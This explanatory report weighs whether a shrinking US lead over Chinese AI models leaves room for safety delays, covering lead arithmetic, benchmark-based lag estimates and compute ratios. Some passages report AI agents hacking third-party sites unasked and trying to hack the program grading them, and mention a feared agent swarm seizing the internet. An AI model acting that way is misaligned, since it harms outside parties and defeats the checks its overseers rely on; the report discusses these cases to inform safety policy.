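# Whether a narrower US lead over China leaves less room for safety delays

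## The claim that a lead can be spent on safety

US artificial intelligence companies have long described themselves as racing against China, and some people who want the US to stay ahead give safety as their reason. They argue that a country whose AI models are well ahead of everyone else's can hold them back for safety checks, but a country with a rival close behind cannot, because the rival may overtake it during a pause. In this argument, the *lead* is the time by which the best US models precede Chinese models of equal capability. The *buffer* is the part of that lead that the US could give up for safety work and still be ahead. If this argument is sound, a narrower lead leaves less room for caution.

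### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known abroad, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, judged that R1 matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Until then the US had seemed comfortably ahead, with at least four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) at or near the highest capability reached anywhere.

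The training cost attracted as much attention as the performance. DeepSeek claimed it was about $6 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, when American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought that people were overreacting. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the cost of building a model of a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year across the industry, and that R1 fit that trend. He conceded that one Chinese company could now build models at or near the frontier, as three to five US companies already could. This mattered much more to him than the fact that the weights were free to download.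 The new competitor also matters more for the buffer argument, since lower costs alone would not have shortened the lead.

### Two kinds of delay

Delaying AI for safety can mean either of two things. In a *release delay*, a company withholds a finished model from the public, usually to test it or add safeguards, while development continues inside the company. In a *development slowdown*, a company improves capabilities more slowly than it could, for example by limiting its compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train, run and experiment with AI models) or by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Advocates of development slowdowns in 2026 call them "pacing". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction and excludes release delays from pacing because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. Others use the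 term more loosely, and IFP, a Washington think tank, complains that it is vague and could cover many policy measures.

According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

Delaying a release affects a company's lead differently from slowing development. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in July. Its engineers keep working on the successor, so in July its best internal system is as far ahead of DeepSeek's as it would have been without the delay. Only the gap between released products has shrunk. If the company instead stops training from January to July, its lead in actual capabilities shrinks too. Someone who fears losing customers has reason to dislike both,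 but someone who fears a Chinese military advantage should worry much more about slowdowns than about release delays, at least if the US government can use unreleased models.

### The advocates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case before R1 existed, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to reach superintelligence, far above the most capable humans. He expects the last stretch to go very fast because AI systems will by then be doing the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. During that stretch, he thinks, developers may need to stop for about six months to get more assurance that they can control what they are building, or move a large share of their compute from capabilities to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

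Safety delays take time that a country must already have to spare. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the US could "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. With a two-month lead, it would have no margin, and he expects it would race through the most dangerous period for fear that China would get through first.

Aschenbrenner also wants the US to use its lead for bargaining. He thinks a treaty between close rivals would not hold because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive military advantage within months. In the arms control of the 1980s, by contrast, the US and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. He argues that once the US is clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. A country that used its whole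 lead for safety work would have nothing left to bargain with, so on his own account only part of the lead is available for that work.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, said in February 2025 that effort was going into winning the race and not into avoiding something that "blows up in our face", as Clarke (2025) reported in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*. In an interview published as VinFuture Prize's *'AI godfather' sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said DeepSeek's rise could sharpen the competition between the superpowers until they overlooked safety. These remarks support the buffer claim's idea that close rivalry crowds out care, but he gives less support to its idea that a larger lead brings safety. In April 2026, he estimated that China was roughly six months behind and told Fortune (2026) that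 the gap did little to reduce the underlying risk and that any meaningful global response would have to include an agreement with China.

In his February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei illustrated the claim with a hypothetical two-year US lead. He said the US could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were evenly matched, the US would have to fear both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it, and he saw no good options in that position. He accepted the standard objection to AI legislation, that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, calling it "absolutely correct".

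His answer was export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A leader can stay ahead by moving faster, but that leaves it less time to be careful. Slowing the follower widens the gap without reducing that time, and gives the US what he called a "larger buffer". He was not confident about any of this and said the approach might prove futile.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to start using the lead to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were taking over more of the work of building their successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program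 grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
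- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Pacing in this sense means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

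Amodei also explains why he saw little sense in earlier calls for a pause, which go back to 2023. Nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or do much to deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

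Under this plan, a slowdown within democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", according to a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If democracies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei therefore asks for a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. He would get it by keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling, and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation.

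In the essay, Amodei hopes for a year or two, but estimates from late 2026 put the lead at six or seven months, so a slowdown by the democracies alone would hit his ceiling before it provided that much time. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or a slowdown in China too. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects his measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years, whereas the swarm he fears is six to twelve months away. On the third step, Kumari reports that Amodei considers narrow agreements with China, such as bans on particular dangerous uses, far more attainable than a broad limit on the rate of development, because the incentive to defect from such a limit could be enormous.

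### The arithmetic

If the leader is *L* months ahead and gives up *D* months of progress while the follower does not slow down, the remaining lead is *L* − *D*. In Amodei's 2025 example, this is 24 − 6 = 18 months, which leaves the US far ahead. The late-2026 estimates suggest a lead of about seven months, which the same delay would cut to about one (7 − 6 = 1). Aschenbrenner's short lead of two months would become a four-month Chinese lead (2 − 6 = −4). The delay uses up a quarter of the lead in the first case and six-sevenths in the second.

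*D* measures lost progress, which may differ from calendar time. A country that develops at a fraction *r* of its former pace for *t* months loses (1 − *r*)*t* months of progress. Developing at half speed for a year therefore loses as much progress as stopping for six months. The follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

| Lead at the start (months) | Lead after a six-month stop | Months at half speed until the follower draws level |
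|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 |

So a seven-month lead allows more than a year of development at half speed, though this uses up the whole lead. Much also depends on the size of *D*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that means lost pace, 2 per cent over a year is about a week, which even a two-month lead could absorb. The buffer argument is about bigger interventions, such as Aschenbrenner's six-month stop or a sustained slowdown under Amodei's plan.

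Few governments would be content to end up one month ahead. If the US has a lead of *L* months and insists on keeping *M* of them in reserve, its buffer for safety delays is only *L* − *M*. With a six-month reserve, a 24-month lead leaves a buffer of 18 months, and a seven-month lead leaves one month. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If every month counts, *M* is as large as *L* and the buffer is zero, however long the measured lead is.

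Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. She reports that several wanted a larger lead so that the US could be comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer. From the policies in force, she infers that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If the lead considered necessary grows with the actual lead, none of it can ever be spent on safety. This is a particular problem for Amodei's position, since he asks both for the largest possible lead and for permission to spend some of it.

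### What the subtraction takes for granted

Anyone who reasons from *L* − *D* relies on at least five premises, and each of them is open to doubt.

The claim requires a lead that can be measured in months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the US is supposed to lead in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that the only lead that matters strategically is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, identifies the real American advantage as having about nine times China's compute. That advantage does not shrink month by month while a company tests a model.

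A month's lead also matters more when AI is improving faster. In the fast stretch that Aschenbrenner describes, a few months could separate systems of roughly human level from substantially superhuman ones. If the US gave up six months of a seven-month lead during that stretch, the remaining month might matter more than half a year did in 2024, and so might the six months it gave up.

The argument also assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows. Of its premises, this one can be measured most directly, and there is reason to doubt it. Chinese developers learn from American models, through distillation and in other ways. ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by 13 or 14 months without this help. If US companies give them less to learn from, China may slow too, and subtracting all of *D* from the lead would then overstate the loss.

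A six-month delay makes nobody safer if the company uses it to work on products, or if researchers have no useful work to do on the model they are holding back. With his bacteria comparison, Amodei in effect concedes that a delay in 2023 would have been largely wasted. His embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders see whether a delay in 2026 is better used, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was, in his judgement, winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow that race.

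Companies' past use of the China argument gives more reason to doubt that they would spend a lead on safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, and that technology companies have since used the race to argue for lighter regulation. A company that invokes China to avoid a rule when the lead is small may well do the same when it is large. However, Amodei says in a follow-up essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

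A company that wanted to use the US lead for safety might not be able to do so alone, because the seven-month lead is measured from whichever US company is in front. Suppose that company is seven months ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it alone pauses for six months, the rival passes it after two. The rival stays five months ahead of China, so the US lead falls from seven months to five, not to one. The frontier still advances by four months' worth of progress during the pause.

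Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that this problem can be solved among Western companies, because one law can bind them all, but that states have no equivalent solution. He added that when a company voluntarily sets an example, its less careful competitors look like targets for regulators. In the 2026 essay, though, Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will need government support. In September 2026 the US government, the only body able to use the national lead for safety, was unwilling to do so or to provide that support. Kumari reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down because he believed the US could not risk losing its lead.

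The remaining premise is that being overtaken would be worse than the danger that a longer delay would avert. Otherwise there is no reason to stop delaying when *L* − *D* reaches zero. Amodei defends this premise in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent, and that if they came through safely, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the rest more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews, none of which a better model supplies. He also finds Amodei inconsistent for warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese state.

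To settle the matter, one would have to compare the fall in the chance of an American accident, multiplied by the harm it would do, with the rise in the chance of a Chinese lead, multiplied by the harm of that lead. The subtraction includes neither quantity. Someone who thinks an accident with superintelligence would kill everyone could rationally accept *D* greater than *L*, while someone who thinks such accidents are very unlikely would object to even a one-month delay.

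A large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that US companies were close to AI with general human-level ability. Beijing could see a large US lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act. Nobody in this exchange estimates the probability of such an attack, but if it rises with *L*, the measures Amodei recommends for enlarging the buffer would also raise the risk of a war over it.

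## How far Chinese models trail, from DeepSeek-R1 to late 2026

Analysts have to infer the US lead in months from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. They take a new Chinese model's score and check how many months earlier a US model first did equally well.

### From scores to months

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores it at 145.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, scores 144.9, so on this measure the Chinese model was almost seven months behind. That lag is uncertain because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. A score at the top of that range would match xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and reduce the lag to four months.

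The same procedure works on a single benchmark, but the result then covers only one kind of task, and only while scores on that benchmark still separate the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it is a mistake to measure all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. If the best models all get nearly full marks on an old test, their scores will be close however much the models differ on harder work.

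The same gap in points can also represent different lags in time. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch's index in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of about four points in 15 months. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that November, a gain of about seven points in seven months. A Chinese model four points behind would have trailed by more than a year at the first rate and by four months at the second.

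Percentage gaps are an even worse measure of how far Chinese models trail. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which sounds like a near tie. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (145.3), was less than 6 per cent behind Gemini 3 Pro, yet no Chinese model had passed o3, which was eight months old. Epoch could also subtract 100 from every score without changing any comparison between models, and the same gap would become 16 per cent. Converting a percentage gap into a lead in time requires knowing how long US developers took to gain the last few per cent.

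Epoch estimates that Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts how long ago the leading US model's score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

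This count grows by a day every day and drops when a Chinese company releases a better model. Suppose US companies release a stronger model every four months, and a Chinese company matches each one seven months after its release. On the day of a match, the next US model is already three months old, so the count is three months. It climbs to seven before the next match and averages five. An analyst who instead reports the age of the US model just matched would get seven months every time. The two methods differ by two months on average, even though they describe the same releases. People who measure the gap on the day of a big Chinese release see it near its lowest point.

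### What R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published the same month as R1, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's performance was close to that of US models seven to ten months older.

Both figures can be right because they describe different models. Amodei's refers to DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and used to build R1. He compared the training dates of V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The two models' releases were six months apart. He added that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, so V3 had not entirely caught up even with the older model.

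R1 could follow o1 more closely because the second stage of training a reasoning model was still new. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, which is expensive, and then use reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. In January 2025 every company was still spending little on this second stage, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong model from the first stage could therefore make a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, as companies raised spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

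Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so his reading needs checking, but his forecast held up well. R1 caught up with the first generation of reasoning models, but OpenAI had announced o3, a second-generation model, a month earlier, on 20 December 2024, and released it the following April. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, more than seven points below o3, and no Chinese model had passed o3 a year after its announcement.

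R1 did more to correct an overestimate of the US lead than to narrow it. The engineering advance was in DeepSeek's V3, which had been public for about a month when the markets panicked. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it let users read its reasoning, which o1 did not. The lead did narrow somewhat. Chinese developers had needed 14 months to pass GPT-4 and only about four to produce a rival to o1-preview, though they built that rival when doing so cost the least. R1 also had less practical effect than its news coverage suggested. Cloutier and colleagues claim, with some exaggeration, that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas they consider the Chinese models of mid-2026 capable of many of the coding tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue.

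### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

The best-documented measurements of later Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier and level with GPT-5.

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

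p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting all the results together, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

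The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 varies widely from test to test. In one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.

V4 was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, but DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made it look much closer. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's published results would place V4 level with US models about two months old. DeepSeek itself conceded in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted by the technology-policy fellow Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

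A model trained on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, whether deliberately or not, will do better on that benchmark than on new work of the same difficulty. The essay *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may suffer more from this than others. It cites a drop in the score of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, on fresh questions, but one model is weak evidence for a national pattern. CAISI's comparison is better evidence because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, PortBench is not public, and the abstract-reasoning test is only partly exposed to outsiders. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

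CAISI is hardly neutral, though, since it says its work helps secure American leadership in AI. Readers who distrust it for that reason can use DeepSeek's figure instead, but even that is well short of parity.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then only weeks old. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The two assessments differ partly because Z.ai's covered coding, while CAISI's covered everything it tested.

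### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days many people thought the US had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena. According to Axios, US policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who now described the gap in weeks.

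Moonshot's own benchmark results also suggested that K3 was close behind the US models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that the US models in Moonshot's comparison were 7, 37 and 49 days old when K3 appeared. By those results, K3 was one to seven weeks behind, but scaling01 does not take them at face value, and after V4 there was good reason not to.

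The view that K3 had practically caught up lasted into the autumn. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) repeats it and describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. The work cost $11.91 with K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test cannot show which model is the most capable.

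*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found that K3 trailed the leading US models on harder tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best US models finished it in six or seven. In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading US models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not give an overall lag in months.

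On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded days after the release, Aqib Zakaria said K3 had dispelled the impression that the US was pulling further ahead. Jordan Schneider replied that K3 was still "pre-Mythos", meaning it could not hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The institutes' results support Schneider. Depending on the task, K3 was slightly ahead of the best US models or far behind them, which an average lag in months doesn't show. Hacking matters more than web design for decisions about safety delays, because agents attacking outside computers led Amodei to call for pacing.

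### Unreleased models

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a US company keeps a finished model to itself for *h*<sub>US</sub> months before releasing it, and a Chinese company keeps its own for *h*<sub>CN</sub> months, then

lead in capability = lead in releases + *h*<sub>US</sub> − *h*<sub>CN</sub>.

In Amodei's comparison, Anthropic released Sonnet roughly two to five months after training it, while DeepSeek released V3 almost immediately, so the gap was six months between releases but seven to ten between training runs. OpenAI announced o3 in December and released it almost four months later, in April. If the December version was already as good as the April one, every lag measured from o3's release is almost four months too short.

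Counting unreleased models would probably widen the US lead, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Chinese developers may hold models back too, and one quick release by DeepSeek does not show that quick releases are the norm.

This also makes published estimates harder to use in the buffer argument, because a release delay shrinks only the public gap. Policymakers who mistake the smaller public gap for a decline in the actual US lead might press US companies to stop delaying.

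### The trend since R1

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing or shrinking. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on LiveBench, a widely used benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap had been 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The underlying scores were 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. This is the best evidence that the gap is narrowing rapidly, but it comes from one benchmark, and the percentage is as hard to convert into months as Stanford's.

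Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the estimate uses data on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its comparison is only a proxy for the gap between China and the US. It is a fairly good proxy, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.

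By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting a wider gap. Its article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the index of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points behind on that index. Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests in the meantime, so only part of the increase from three points to 18 reflects Chinese models falling further behind. The article forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. It also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months as if it applied to AI capabilities in general, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking ability.

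| Date | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 and o1-preview, by release | 4 | Release dates |
| January 2025 | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by training | 7–10 | Amodei |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, average | 7 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | V4 and the frontier, DeepSeek's estimate | 3–6 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| April 2026 | V4 and the frontier, independent tests | 8 | CAISI |
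| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | Chinese and US models, forecast | up to 9 | Tom's Hardware |

These estimates suggest that the US lead has stayed at roughly six to eight months since R1. The shorter figures come from a developer's account of its own model, from a comparison of open with closed models, or from the favourable moment when R1 appeared. Some independent evidence does point to narrowing. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the UK institute's estimate for open models fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. McGuire, however, saw no sign in V4 that the gap was shrinking, and thought it might be widening because US companies were using AI to speed up their research. A change of one or two months in either direction would be hard to detect with these methods. Qian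 observes that people kept describing China as catching up throughout a year when evaluations consistently found it behind.

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. At the pace of 2023 and early 2024, models gained about two points on Epoch AI's index in seven months. At the pace of 2025, they gained about seven. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by eight points and by four months, which works out to two points a month. At that rate, a seven-month lead equals about 14 points, nearly the gap between R1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

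## The reply that the US lead in computing power was still large

DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap between released models but did not increase China's supply of chips. Several researchers who responded to the alarm in early 2025 said computing power was the more durable American advantage. If they were right, the US may have more room for caution than a seven-month lead suggests. A company with several times as many chips as its rival can use some of them for safety work and still match the rival's research.

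### The case in early 2025

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to do more with fewer. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective, because real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023.

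Lennart Heim, who led the compute team at RAND, an American research organisation, gave a fuller answer that April in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He predicted that China would match US models within the year and argued that this would settle little. He compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make it in large numbers or try out many new designs. Even US companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China can find enough for a few important projects. Its shortage instead limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve. Heim suggested thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, including in AI research.

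That July, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) went further and expected the gap between US and Chinese models to widen as the controls took hold, because the experiments that make models more efficient also require compute. Neither forecast has come true so far. Chinese models did not catch up in 2025, and the lead in months has stayed roughly the same.

Heim wanted the US to use its chips to spread AI through its economy, and he was not writing about safety delays. The idea that the same chips could give the US time for caution came later, and it depends on how large the advantage is and what the US can do with it.

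### Why the published ratios differ

Heim's figures for the US lead do not quite agree. The text of RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a reprint of his article, puts US compute capacity at "roughly 10 times" China's. Its chart gives the US 77 per cent and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. The remaining 11 per cent is in other countries, where Chinese companies rent some chips. If they rented all of it, the ratio would fall to about 3.3 to 1.

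The size of the US lead also depends on whether countries or companies are compared. According to Epoch AI, frontier companies did not yet use most AI compute in May 2026. Parrack puts the ratio between the two countries at about 9 to 1, but the ratio between a leading US company and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, however, the top US companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same figure for the two countries as a whole.

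The measured US lead depends heavily on which Chinese companies an analyst picks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the startups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A comparison with a larger company such as ByteDance or Alibaba would give a much smaller ratio, which may explain why Parrack's is so low.

Other figures cover new chips rather than a country's total stock. IFP projected how much compute each country would add in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten reports the results as a US lead of 31 to 1 without smuggling, 10 to 1 with smuggling at its usual rate, and about 2 to 1 if the US allowed direct sales of advanced chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Nvidia's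 lead over Huawei would then be 25 to 1 in 2026 and 50 to 1 in 2027, but this comparison leaves out the American chips that reach China and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

| Source | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, chart | National capacity, 2025 | 6.4 |
| Parrack | National capacity, 2026 | 9 |
| Astral Codex Ten | National capacity, 2025 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Access to compute if the US tightens its controls | 11 |
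| ChinaTalk | Top companies, with rented chips | 16 |
| Parrack | One leading company in each country | 3.5 |
| Astral Codex Ten, from IFP | Compute added in 2026 | 2 to 31 |

The ratio of US to Chinese computing power matters for how many AI systems each country can run. The ratio between individual US and Chinese companies matters more for the speed of research, as long as companies do not share their chips.

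### From compute to research speed

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, asks whether the US would put its national security at too much risk by pacing its frontier research while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer.

Parrack begins with the national ratio of 9 to 1 in computing power and narrows it to 3.5 to 1 between individual companies. More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. However, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both companies start from equally capable models.

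Suppose that research speed grows as a power of compute:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)<sup>α</sup>.

Parrack's two figures imply α = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A company that doubles its compute would therefore work about 1.4 times as fast.

To match its Chinese counterpart's research speed, the US company needs the same amount of compute, which is 29 per cent (1/3.5) of what it has. It could put the other 71 per cent into safety, security or serving customers. Parrack also suggests setting research compute at twice China's. This would take 57 per cent of the US company's chips, and its research would still be about 1.4 times as fast as its counterpart's, so its lead would grow during the slowdown.

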